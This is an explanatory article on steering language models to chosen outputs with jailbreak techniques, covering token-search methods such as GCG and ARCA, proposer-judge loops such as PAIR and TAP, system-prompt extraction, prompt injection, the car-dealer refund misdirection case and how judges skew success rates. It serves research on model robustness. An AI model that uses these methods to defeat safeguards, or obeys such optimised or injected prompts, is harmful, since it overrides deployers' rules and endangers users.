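# Steering language models to a chosen output with jailbreak techniques, and where elicitation becomes attack

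## What it means to aim a prompt at one chosen output

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text, called the prompt. People usually write prompts to get an answer they do not yet have, but some choose the output first and then look for a prompt that makes the model produce it. This target output can be a string, a claim or a behaviour. Safety researchers use target outputs to find out how a model behaves outside the cases its developer tested, while attackers use them to get a particular sentence out of somebody else's chatbot. Because the methods overlap a good deal, it is hard to say where this kind of research ends and attack begins.

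### Tokens and the probability of a string

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *LLM Security*, a survey of attacks and defences by Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), describes how a program generates text by repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the text and running the network again. In sampling, the program draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can give different replies. In greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable token.

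Each token's probability depends on everything before it, so the probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt x and a target y of H tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_H | x, y₁, …, y_H₋₁)

The elicitation probability is the chance that a given prompt yields the target output when the model's reply is sampled. Suppose the target has ten tokens and an ordinary prompt gives each of them a probability of 0.01. The elicitation probability is then 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, so in practice the target would never appear. If a different prompt to the same model raises each token's probability to 0.95, the elicitation probability becomes 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and the target appears in roughly three replies out of five.

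A single unlikely token makes the whole target string unlikely. With nine tokens at 0.95 and one still at 0.01, the string's probability is about 0.006. Longer strings are also less likely at the same probability per token. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used target strings with an average of 16 tokens and a maximum of 44. At 0.95 per token, a 16-token string has a probability of 0.44 and a 44-token string about 0.10. Because these products quickly become tiny, researchers use the negative logarithm, −log p(y | x), which turns the product into a sum. They call this the loss, and they look for a prompt that makes it low. In the ten-token example, raising every token's probability from 0.01 to 0.95 reduces the loss from about 46 to about 0.5.

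Greedy decoding produces a target string if every token in it is the model's top choice, given the prompt and the part of the target already written. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) gives this token-by-token test as the standard check. A token can be the top choice without being likely, however. If a target has ten tokens and each is the top choice with a probability of 0.4, greedy decoding produces the string every time, but sampling produces it about once in ten thousand tries. A claim that a model "produces" a string therefore means little without the decoding method.

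### Safeguards, jailbreaks and elicitation

After a model has learned to continue text from the internet, its developer trains it further on human feedback about its replies. Part of this is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. Some developers publish the behaviour they are aiming for. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains OpenAI's framework for this. A business that builds a product on the model then adds a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that comes before the user's message and that the user normally does not see. Many deployments also run a safety classifier, a separate model that checks prompts or replies and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

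Refusal training and the system prompt both act through next-token probabilities. Refusal training changes the network so that forbidden continuations become unlikely, and the system prompt is simply more text in front of the reply. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that the model has no internal separation between data and instructions, only a next token. Neither safeguard removes a string from the model the way deleting a record removes it from a database. *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything* (Geiping, Shu and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof by Wolf and colleagues that, under some assumptions, a long enough prompt exists to elicit any behaviour whose probability is above zero, even after training on human feedback. The proof does not show how to find that prompt. A safety classifier sits outside the model, so it can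 block a reply however probable that reply was.

A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that makes a model produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. Geiping and colleagues give the example of an email assistant that opens a malicious message and follows its instructions to copy the owner's inbox to the sender. Elicitation, the broadest term, covers any search for inputs that bring out a capability, a piece of knowledge or a behaviour of a model, whether or not a safeguard stands in the way. Targeted elicitation is the kind that succeeds only if the model produces the target output.

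### An exact string, a claim, a behaviour

The strictest target is an exact string. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) define the task as finding the prompt x that maximises p(y | x), the probability of a given output y. For harmful strings, they count an attempt as successful only if greedy decoding produces y. Zou and colleagues also require an exact match. Their test set, AdvBench, contains 500 harmful strings, including threats, profanity and misinformation.

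The target string need not be harmful or even meaningful. Geiping and colleagues tried to make Llama-2-7B-chat, a chat model from Meta, produce a chosen sequence of random numbers. The model had a 0% probability of producing the sequence in ordinary conversation, but it did so every time after 256 tokens chosen by an optimiser. Their usual scoring is laxer than exact matching. They sample 50 replies to each prompt, measure how much of the target each reply contains, and report the average as the attack success rate. That term normally means the share of attempts that succeed under a stated rule, but with their scoring, a rate of 80% need not mean that four in five replies matched the target exactly.

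If the target is a particular claim or answer, any wording that expresses it counts. Li and colleagues took common misconceptions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch false beliefs, and looked for prompts that would make the model support the wrong answer. Exact matching doesn't work here because the same falsehood can be worded in many ways. They instead used a second model, the verifier, to check whether the reply supports the chosen answer to the chosen question. The score is the probability that the verifier assigns to "yes".

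This makes the result depend on how the verifier interprets the reply. One target was the misconception that a vampire's bite will turn a person into a vampire. The prompt that worked was a piece of first-person horror, and the model continued in that style. The reply supports the claim, as the rule requires, but few readers would take it for a sincere statement about vampires. Another target was the belief that red makes bulls angry. The published reply credits both the movement and the colour of the matador's cape with provoking the bull, which is close to the misconception but not quite the same. Li and colleagues also report that the success rate on these misconceptions rose from about 85% with 25 candidate prompts per target to 93% when they pooled 75.

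A type of behaviour is an even looser target. Li and colleagues extracted descriptions of aberrant behaviour from the DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual of mental disorders. One target was a reply suggesting that the speaker suppresses intrusive thoughts through repetitive actions. A verifier again decided whether each reply fitted the description, though such descriptions leave room for interpretation.

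Other behaviours can be measured without a judge. Geiping and colleagues optimised a prompt to keep Llama-2 writing without stopping, and measured the result by counting tokens. The average reply grew from 128 tokens to 6,019. They also made the model recite its system prompt despite an explicit instruction to keep it secret. System prompts differ between deployments, so no single string could serve as the target. The researchers instead trained the attack on many system prompts and tested it on others, comparing each reply with the hidden text.

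### How this differs from a general jailbreak

Most early attacks on chat models aimed more broadly, to get past the safety training and make the model comply in any words. The second half of AdvBench tests for such general jailbreaks with 500 harmful instructions. Zou and colleagues count a success when the model makes a reasonable attempt to carry out the instruction, and they accept that a human may have to judge this.

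Let C be the set of all replies that comply with a request. A general jailbreak prompt x succeeds with a probability equal to the sum of the probabilities of every reply in C, while the probability that x elicits one exact string y is p(y | x), a single term in that sum. Instructions for almost anything can be phrased in a vast number of ways, so the sum can be close to 1 while every term is negligible.

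Zou and colleagues considered designing their attack to make the model produce one specific harmful text. They decided against it because many other texts would also fulfill the request, some of them more likely, and because it would tie the attack to one request. They wanted a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that works across many different forbidden requests. They instead targeted a short opening in which the model agrees and restates the request, and left the rest of the reply open. Their general jailbreak therefore includes a short exact-string target, but only as a means of getting the model to carry out the request. A reply that opens agreeably and then fails to do so does not count as a success. They did not target the first word alone because a prompt that changed the subject and asked for a joke could also produce a cheerful first word.

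How hard it is to obtain a target output depends on what the attacker may change in the prompt, as well as on how narrow the target is. For any one prompt, a specific string that complies with the request can never be more probable than compliance in general. Yet exact strings were not always harder to obtain in tests. When Zou and colleagues attacked one target at a time, they obtained 88% of exact strings and 99% of behaviours from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, but 57% of strings and 56% of behaviours from Llama-2-7B-chat. For strings, the optimiser could fill the whole user message, whereas for behaviours it could only add a suffix to an existing harmful request.

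The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks predates chatbots. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) calls an altered image a targeted adversarial example if a classifier assigns it one chosen wrong label, and an untargeted one if any wrong label will do. It describes untargeted attacks as strictly less powerful. The survey *Security Matters* (2018) notes that "targeted" once referred to a particular input but now commonly refers to a particular output. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) extended the idea from labels to language by barely altering recordings so that a speech-to-text system transcribed them as any phrase the researchers chose.

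### Targets that break no content rule

A general jailbreak tries to get something forbidden, but a prompt aimed at one chosen output may target text that is innocent in form. Geiping and colleagues set up Llama-2-7B-chat as a car dealer's chatbot, loosely based on a real incident. The system prompt stated that all sales were final, that the chatbot's answers were legally binding on the dealer, and that it must never give a refund. The attack added 64 optimised tokens after the customer's question to make the model agree to a full refund and ask for bank details, and it succeeded 100% of the time. A similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter version succeeded 41% of the time. These models date from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

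The output in this example is much the same sentence that an honest shop sends its customers every day. It contains no threats or dangerous instructions, so a filter for harmful content would have no reason to stop it. It is wrong only because the dealer had forbidden it, and a safeguard would need access to the dealer's policy to detect the problem. The random numbers are even more innocuous, since no rule forbade them.

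Steering a model to chosen words is not in itself an attack. If a user asks a model to repeat a sentence, in most cases it will. The target is exact and the elicitation probability is close to 1, but the model has done what the user openly asked. Developers' rules allow such requests even with some sensitive material. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises an earlier edition of OpenAI's rules as letting the model transform text that the user supplies even if it contains restricted content, such as hazardous information, but never if it contains sexual content involving minors.

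Whether a request is an attack can depend on the circumstances. Zou and colleagues chose the AdvBench strings as text that most safety-trained models will not produce when asked directly, so anyone who then looks for another way to elicit them is working against a safeguard. If the instruction to repeat text comes from a web page the model is reading for a user, it is prompt injection. A customer might also get a dealer's chatbot to repeat a refund promise, then present the reply as the dealer's word. Whether that is legally an attack is a separate question from how the customer obtained the words.

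Repetition is a problem for research because it works so well that a search for prompts can settle on it. Li and colleagues trained a model to write prompts, rewarding it mainly for the probability of the target. In some training runs, it ended up mostly putting the target into the prompt and asking for it back. They accept this as one valid strategy, but it reveals little beyond the prompted model's ability to copy. When they changed the training to penalise strategies already found, the prompt-writing model produced other kinds of prompt, including some that led up to the target as a natural continuation.

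## Searching over tokens for an exact string

When the target output is an exact string, finding a prompt becomes a search over sequences of tokens. Someone fixes the target and the length of the prompt, and a program looks for the sequence that gives the target the lowest loss. The program can't try every sequence. Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, for example, allows about 10⁹⁰ prompts of 20 tokens. Instead, the program usually starts with an arbitrary prompt and improves it one token at a time.

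### How Greedy Coordinate Gradient works

The best-known program of this kind is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It relies on the gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss responds to a very small change in the input. Tokens do not change by small amounts, since each position in the prompt holds either one token or another. GCG therefore represents a token as a one-hot vector, a list with one number for every token in the vocabulary, in which the current token has a 1 and all the others have a 0. If these numbers could vary continuously, the loss would have a gradient with respect to each of them. Let gᵢ(v) be that gradient for token v at position i. Replacing the current token xᵢ with v should then change the loss by roughly

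gᵢ(v) − gᵢ(xᵢ)

One backward pass through the network gives this estimate for every token at every position. GCG then repeats four steps:

1. At each position, it lists the k tokens with the most promising estimates.
2. It draws B swaps at random from these lists. Each swap changes one token at one position.
3. It runs the network on each of the B changed prompts and computes the actual loss.
4. It keeps the changed prompt with the lowest loss and starts again from there.

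Zou and colleagues optimised 20 tokens for 500 rounds, with k = 256 and B = 512. A vocabulary of 32,000 gives 640,000 possible swaps in each round. The gradient narrows these to 5,120, and the program tests about a tenth of those. The third step needs this test because the estimates are only reliable for small changes, and replacing a whole token is a large one. An earlier program, AutoPrompt, also ranks swaps by gradient, but it picks one position per round and tests swaps only there. GCG considers all positions at once, and this small difference had a large effect on the results.

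GCG does not require the target to be harmful. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) uses it to recover facts that someone has overwritten in a model, by searching for a single prefix that makes the original answers more probable than the edited ones across many questions. *The Safety Operator* (2026) uses GCG to find tokens to append to a safety instruction, with a loss that contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones.

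### Exact strings and compliant replies

Zou and colleagues tested GCG and three older programs on the first 100 strings in AdvBench, which require an exact match, and the first 100 behaviours, which require only compliance. The table gives each program's success rate (%) when it attacked one target at a time.

| Program | Vicuna-7B, strings | Vicuna-7B, behaviours | Llama-2-7B-chat, strings | Llama-2-7B-chat, behaviours |
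|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PEZ | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 3 | 45 |
| GCG | 88 | 99 | 57 | 56 |

Both models date from 2023, so the rates themselves now matter less than the gap between strings and behaviours. AutoPrompt obtained nearly every behaviour from Vicuna but only a quarter of the strings. An exact match fails if one token is wrong, so the search has to continue until the loss is very low. On the Vicuna strings, AutoPrompt reduced the average loss to 0.5, while GCG reduced it to 0.1 and matched more than three times as many. Many wordings satisfy a behaviour, and the request is already in the prompt, so the optimised suffix only has to get the model to answer it, whereas a prompt for an exact string also has to supply the content.

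GCG on Llama-2 is the exception, with almost equal rates. When the program searched for behaviours, it could only add a suffix, and it probably also failed on many behaviours for which a working suffix existed. Separate searches for each behaviour succeeded on 56% of them, but when Zou and colleagues optimised a single suffix on 25 behaviours together, it worked on 88% of those and on 84% of 100 behaviours not used in the search.

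A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot produce the target. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) tested this more directly on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-1.7B. The target was an internal state associated with answering in German, not a string. In place of the 20 suffix tokens, the researchers optimised 20 vectors that could take any values. At the normal strength, the models answered in German on 97% and 93% of 30 prompts, far more reliably than with real tokens. Nobody can type such vectors into a chat window, but the result suggests that much of the difficulty lies in searching over tokens, and that better search programs could find prompts that GCG misses.

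### Searching for the prompt and the output together

GCG needs a target string written in advance, but an auditor looking for failures before a model's release often knows what kind of failure to look for and not its exact wording. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent (ARCA), an algorithm that searches for the prompt and the output at the same time.

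The auditor writes a score φ(x, o) for any pair of prompt x and output o. To find harmless-looking prompts with toxic completions, for example, the score rewards a non-toxic x and a toxic o. The search should find a pair with a high score in which o is what the model actually produces from x under greedy decoding. That last condition has no usable gradient, so ARCA instead maximises

φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

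where λ sets the weight of the second term. If p(o | x) is above one half, every token in o must be the model's top choice, and greedy decoding is certain to produce it. Jones and colleagues found that it often does so at much lower probabilities.

ARCA updates one token at a time, in the prompt or in the output. The gradient at an output token reflects how that token affects the probability of later tokens, but not the token's own probability, so it is zero at the last token. A single forward pass gives the missing probability exactly for every candidate token, and ARCA adds it to its estimate of each candidate's score. For the remaining terms, it averages gradients taken at several random tokens. It then computes the true score for the most promising candidates, as GCG does.

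AutoPrompt lacks this correction and never found a non-toxic prompt with a toxic completion, while ARCA found them reliably. ARCA also found French and German prompts that GPT-2 continued in English. When Jones and colleagues fixed the output in advance, they did not let the prompt share any tokens with it, which ruled out simply asking the model to repeat it. With the names of the 100 US senators as targets, ARCA found a prompt for 72% of them on average in GPT-2, compared with 58% for AutoPrompt. Some of the prompts exposed errors, such as a prompt for the governor of Florida that GPT-2 completed with the name of a former governor.

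The targets were very short, however. Jones and colleagues searched for prompts of two to eight tokens that would produce toxic comments of one to three tokens, and at three tokens every program failed more than half the time. Some of those comments may have been impossible to produce with any prompt under greedy decoding. Among the three-token comments that at least one program produced from GPT-2, ARCA succeeded on 58% and AutoPrompt on 29%. The models tested, GPT-2 and GPT-J, were also not safety-trained chat models. A few months later, GCG matched strings averaging 16 tokens on safety-trained chat models, though it used longer prompts.

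Writing φ is also difficult. Jones and colleagues first considered scoring toxicity with a neural network, but the search found outputs that the network wrongly classified as toxic. They switched to a cruder score that adds up the toxicity of individual tokens.

### One optimiser for many targets

Geiping and colleagues kept GCG as the search program and varied the target. In their general formulation, the attack tokens x sit between a context before them, c_S, and a context after them, c_E, and t is the target. The search minimises the average loss over a collection of such cases:

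minimise over x: E[ L(c_S, x, c_E, t) ]

With one context and one target, this is the ordinary search for an exact string. Using many contexts requires the search to find tokens that work in all of them, and the target can vary with the context. For extracting hidden system prompts, setting t equal to c_S made the system prompt itself the correct output in every context. The best published example reproduced 90% of the text of system prompts not used in the search.

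The refund from the car dealer's chatbot is an example of what they call misdirection. Another example made Llama-2-7B-chat return a chosen web address. The search could use only Chinese characters, and the resulting prompt was gibberish to a Chinese reader but might look harmless to someone pasting it in for translation. Control attacks target the special token that ends a reply. Sixteen optimised tokens were enough to make the model stop at once, whatever came before them. For the endless replies described earlier, which they class as denial of service, the target was a short greeting repeated 24 times. The greeting served only to start the model repeating, after which the output drifted into gibberish.

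In Geiping and colleagues' numbers test, 256 optimised tokens made Llama-2-7B-chat produce a chosen random 15-digit number every time. This is the clearest case of eliciting an exact string. The overlap score they used can hide partial matches, but the average was 100%, so every output matched in full. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 behaved similarly. Longer numbers needed longer prompts, and the number of prompt tokens may grow faster than the length of the target, though they treat this as uncertain because the results were noisy and depend on how good the optimiser is. Because the prompt is so much longer than the output, it is also debatable how much of the result comes from the model, which a later section discusses.

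Forcing a model to output a string does not control what follows it. When eight or sixteen tokens made Llama-2-13B-chat begin with a profanity, the reply continued with a statement that this was a safe and respectful space. The rest of the reply is the important part in most jailbreaks, although it does not matter for the numbers test.

### Why jailbreak searches aim at an agreeable opening

Someone who wants a model to comply with a request usually does not know the text of the answer, so they have no exact string to target. Zou and colleagues instead targeted a short, agreeable opening. The loss on that opening is easy to compute, and they expected a model that began this way to go on to answer the request.

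Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, explain what goes wrong. Let a be the agreeable opening and c any continuation. Then

p(a | x) = Σ p(a, c | x)

where the sum runs over all possible continuations, the harmless ones included. A search can make the opening almost certain and still get nothing useful after it. Zhu and colleagues ran 800 GCG attacks on Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 and labelled the replies by hand. About 90% of the attacks failed. A lower loss made outright refusals rarer, but more of the replies then stopped after the opening or turned the request into a joke, and the failure rate stayed above 80%. To rule out a weak optimiser as the cause, the researchers wrote the opening directly into the model's reply and let the model continue. There were no more outright refusals, but the failure rate remained high. Even a perfect search for this opening would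 therefore have failed most of the time.

The standard opening was also needlessly hard to elicit from Llama-3, which normally begins its replies with a different word. Changing the opening to start with that word lowered the loss and raised the success rate.

Zhu and colleagues still targeted the opening of the response, but chose that opening separately for each model and request. They generated candidates with models that had no refusal training, then favoured those that were already fairly probable and that the target model tended to continue with a complete and relevant answer. GCG then targeted the best candidate or several at once. The success rate on Llama-3 rose from 16% to 70% with a 40-token suffix, and from 14% to 80% when the search covered the whole prompt. The same language model judged the candidate openings and the final results, which could bias the results in the method's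 favour, but three other judges also found large improvements.

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, went further and gave up the fixed string as the goal. Their search maximises the average score that a judge gives to the model's replies:

maximise over x: E[ r(y) ], with y sampled from p(y | x)

where r(y) is close to 1 for a harmful reply and close to 0 for a harmless one. In each round the program collects up to four replies, yᵢ, with scores rᵢ, and looks for a prompt that increases

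Σ (rᵢ − average score of the other replies) × log p(yᵢ | x)

This makes replies with above-average scores more probable and the others less probable. The old objective is the special case where the agreeable opening is the only reply considered and has a score of 1. The program still includes that opening as a starting point because the model rarely produces anything harmful to learn from at first.

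With the rest of GCG unchanged, the new objective raised the success rate on 200 harmful requests from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B and from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B. On a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a training method meant to interrupt harmful replies, it raised the rate from 2% to 23%. The paper's abstract gives 50% for the defended model, but that figure covers only requests on which attacks had already worked against the undefended model, and the search started from the harmful replies those attacks had produced. As with Zhu and colleagues, the judge that guided the GCG search also scored the results, so some of the gain may come from fitting that particular judge.

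In another experiment, the program chose its swaps at random and used the new objective only to pick the best one. It still beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin. On Llama 3, at least, the choice of objective mattered more than the gradient.

### How the counting rule changes the result

Early rules for deciding whether a model had complied were crude. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of about thirty listed phrases, most of them apologies or refusals. A reply can avoid all of these phrases and still be useless. When Geiping and colleagues optimised a prompt to make a list of refusals unlikely, Llama-2 still refused, but in Shakespearean English.

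Later judges are better but still make mistakes. On Gemma-2, Zhu and colleagues checked by hand and counted about 10% of attacks as successful, while existing judges gave rates of up to nearly 40%. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) compared simple checks of how a reply begins with GPT-4o's judgments and found that the checks consistently overstated success. High success rates from 2023 and 2024 that rest on such checks deserve some suspicion.

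The misstated goal also remains a problem. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) optimised a universal suffix for two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The suffix made them comply, but they wrote about unrelated subjects such as Marvel characters and fitness tips. Their responses to the requests used in the search averaged 0.05 and 0.03 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The same method reached about 0.28 on Llama-3.1-8B, both on those requests and on new ones.

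### Weights and computing cost

GCG and ARCA need white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights and gradients. Anyone can download an open model and run the search on it. Developers of closed models usually let outsiders see only the model's replies, which is called black-box access. The developers have full access, so these methods suit internal audits of closed models better than outside ones.

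The search also takes a lot of computation. With the settings of Zou and colleagues, it runs the network on 256,000 changed prompts for each target. Geiping and colleagues ran up to 3,000 rounds on harder problems, which is about 1.5 million prompts. Geisler and colleagues used graphics processors with 80 GB of memory for models of at most 8 billion parameters, and limited some comparisons to 50 requests to save computing time. The outcome also depends on chance, because the program draws its swaps at random. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) generated 100 different suffixes for each of 100 requests by changing only the random seed.

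Published white-box results therefore come mostly from small models. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* describes its attack on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters, as the first successful use of GCG on a model of that size. It also found lower success rates on larger models. That could mean larger models are more robust, or only that they are harder to search.

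### Transfer to closed models

An attacker without access to a model's weights can run the search on an open model and try the result on the closed one. In 2023, Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco and tried several of them on each request to closed models. At least one suffix worked on 87% of requests to GPT-3.5, 66% to PaLM-2 and 47% to GPT-4, but on only 2% to Claude 2. They suggested that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's replies. With longer searches, transfer improved at first and then declined as the suffixes became too closely fitted to the open models.

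More recent tests of GCG have found much less transfer. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) optimised injected text on Qwen3-4B and tried it on seven other models. On Qwen3-235B, a much larger model from the same family, the text succeeded 24% of the time when optimised for a single task and 30% when optimised for many. Both rates were below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Snare* (2026) found almost no transfer in either direction even between open models and copies of them that the researchers had adapted with their own defence.

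*Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) searches for jailbreaks differently, using diffusion language models, which generate a text's tokens in parallel instead of one after another. Its jailbreaks also transferred to closed models, succeeding 52.4% of the time against Claude-4.5-Haiku, the most resistant of them. Low transfer is therefore a weakness of GCG suffixes, and does not show that closed models are safe from prompts developed on other models.

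These recent rates are for injected tasks and general jailbreaks. An exact string is likely to transfer less well, because the second model has to produce the same tokens in the same order. In an early test, Jones and colleagues took 100 prompts that GPT-2 completed with a chosen two-token comment and gave them to GPT-3, which produced even the first token in only half the cases.

### Unreadable prompts

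Prompts found with GCG usually look like random text, but Geiping and colleagues found patterns in them. Many contain fragments of code or words from other languages, and some leave brackets open, which the model then closes in its reply as if it were still completing the user's message. Others use "glitch tokens", which are in the vocabulary but rarely appear in the training data. The prompts become harder to interpret as they get longer.

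Some token sequences cannot be typed, because converting them to text and tokenizing that text again produces a different sequence. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* therefore searches only over sequences that this process leaves unchanged.

A search can also favour readable text. Jones and colleagues added a term that rewards prompts to which a language model assigns high probability, and sometimes fixed the first words by hand. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) uses a diffusion model to guide the search towards coherent prompts. It reports a 94% success rate on Qwen-2.5-7B, but that figure is for harmful requests in general, not exact strings. Li and colleagues instead trained a second language model to write the prompts.

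## Searching in readable language for a chosen behaviour

A search can use a language model to write whole prompts instead of swapping tokens one at a time. The model can read a failed reply and try a different approach, and its prompts are ordinary text. This method suits behaviours better than exact strings, because a person can describe a behaviour and a second model can judge whether a reply fits the description. The measured success rate therefore also depends on how often the judge is wrong.

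### A loop of proposer, tested model and judge

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced the best-known early method of this kind, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). It starts from a description of the harmful content wanted and repeats four steps:

1. A proposer, which is an ordinary language model with instructions to find a jailbreak, writes a prompt.
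2. The tested model replies.
3. A judge reads the prompt and the reply and decides whether they amount to a jailbreak.
4. If they do not, the proposer receives the prompt, the reply and the score, and writes a new prompt.

The proposer receives the whole history of attempts, while the tested model receives each prompt in a new conversation. Chao and colleagues ran 30 parallel loops of up to three rounds for each request, so no search used more than 90 queries.

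On 100 harmful requests, PAIR succeeded 88% of the time against Vicuna-13B and needed about 10 queries per success. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the token search described earlier, succeeded 56% of the time with about 256,000 queries per request. PAIR needs only a model's replies, so Chao and colleagues could also test it on closed models. It succeeded on 48% of requests with GPT-4 and 73% with Gemini Pro, but only 3% and 0% with two Claude models. Against Llama-2-7B-chat, PAIR reached only 4% and GCG 2%. Zou and colleagues had reported 56% for GCG on that model, but they used different requests and a different rule for counting success. These models are now old, and the rates are mainly useful for comparing the methods.

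PAIR searches for general jailbreaks, because the judge accepts any harmful reply that fits the request. To search for a particular claim or behaviour, one would keep the loop and change the judge's question.

### A fixed opening restricts the search

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) extends PAIR. The proposer writes several variations of each prompt, and only the best-scoring ones go on to the next round. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting (PCAP)* (Morasso, Halimi and colleagues, 2026) runs several TAP searches in parallel and gives each proposer a different invented persona to write as, along with descriptions of a few attack strategies. The paper tests this on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with 50 harmful requests.

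TAP's standard instructions to the proposer include a fixed target string, an agreeable opening like the one GCG targets. Morasso and colleagues noticed that some proposers, notably Kimi K2.5, mostly wrote prompts built around this string. They removed the string from the instructions and reran the experiment with five proposers. Queries per request fell by 31–39%. Every proposer found more successful prompts, and the range of success rates rose from 81–98% to 97–100%.

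Morasso and colleagues conclude that the string had limited the proposers' creativity, and that the search became more diverse without it. The figures clearly support the gain in efficiency. The gain in diversity is more of an interpretation, because the comparison counts successful prompts without measuring how much they differ.

The string also makes PCAP harder to compare with plain TAP. With Granite 3.3 8B as the proposer, plain TAP succeeded on 88.7% of requests. Adding personas and strategies but keeping the string lowered this to 81.2%, and removing the string raised it to 98.7%. With Llama 3.3 70B, personas and strategies raised the rate from 57.7% to 96.6% even with the string. Most of that gain probably came from the strategies, which raised the rate by 34.7 points when tested without personas. The personas mainly increased the number of successful prompts per request.

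### Rewording a refused request

*Adversarial Reframing* (Sakib, Kar and Das, 2026) presents its method, THREAT, as targeted generation. The target is the intent of a request that the model has refused, not an output fixed in advance, and THREAT searches for another wording of the request that the model will answer.

In each round, a language model writes five rewordings. The program discards any that lead to a refusal, and any that are too close to the previous version or too far from it in meaning. From the rest, it keeps the one with the largest gain

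f_safe(xᵢ) − f_safe(xᵢ₋₁)

where f_safe is a score between 0 and 1 for how safe a prompt appears. The search stops when the score passes 0.95.

This objective does not measure whether the reply is harmful. The limits on meaning are also very loose, allowing any similarity between 0.05 and 0.98. In the published example, five rewordings turn a request for help promoting hate speech into a question about how to avoid causing social division, which a model can answer without doing any harm.

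Fewer refusals are weak evidence of a successful attack. GPT-4o refused 846 of 1,390 original prompts about hazardous information but only 15 of the reworded ones. For another dataset, Sakib and colleagues compared the replies with safe and unsafe reference answers. In the five categories they list, only 265 of 499 replies (53%) were closer to the unsafe answers.

They also compared THREAT with earlier methods, using a judge model to decide whether each reply was harmful. The table gives success rates (%). The two models marked RR are versions hardened against jailbreaks.

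| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B-RR | Mistral-7B-v2-RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 32 | 2 | 6 |
| Prompt + Random Search | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 36 | – | – |
| PAIR | 34 | 22 | 32 |
| TAP-T | 48 | 32 | 40 |
| Adversarial Reasoning | 60 | 44 | 70 |
| THREAT, reply must carry out the request | 72.8 | 64.4 | 54.1 |
| THREAT, reply need only fail to challenge it | 72.5 | 67.8 | 70.3 |

The figures for the earlier methods count a reply as a success only if it carries out the request. By that rule, THREAT does best on the two Llama models but scores 16 points below Adversarial Reasoning on Mistral. It matches Adversarial Reasoning there only if replies that merely fail to challenge the request also count as successes.

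The stricter rule has problems too. One request was for an email persuading a named person to click on a malware link, and the model wrote a persuasive one with a placeholder for the link. Sakib and colleagues explain that this reply does not count under the stricter rule because it contains no technical instructions, although the request was only for an email.

### How a judge's mistakes change the success rate

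Chao and colleagues tested six judges on 100 pairs of prompts and replies, about half of them jailbreaks. They took the majority vote of three expert annotators as the correct answer.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless replies counted as jailbreaks | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Llama-13B classifier from a 2023 competition | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| List of refusal phrases | 80% | 23% | 16% |
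| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned BERT model | 66% | 4% | 74% |

If a judge scores one reply per request, the effect of these errors is easy to calculate. Let s be the true success rate, f the share of harmless replies that the judge wrongly counts, and m the share of jailbreaks that it misses. The reported rate is then

s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f

If 10% of replies were harmful, the measured rate would be about 24% with GPT-4 as the judge and about 12% with Llama Guard. If 80% were harmful, the measured rates would be 78% and only 44%. A judge that often counts harmless replies as harmful therefore distorts results most on well-defended models, where nearly all replies are harmless.

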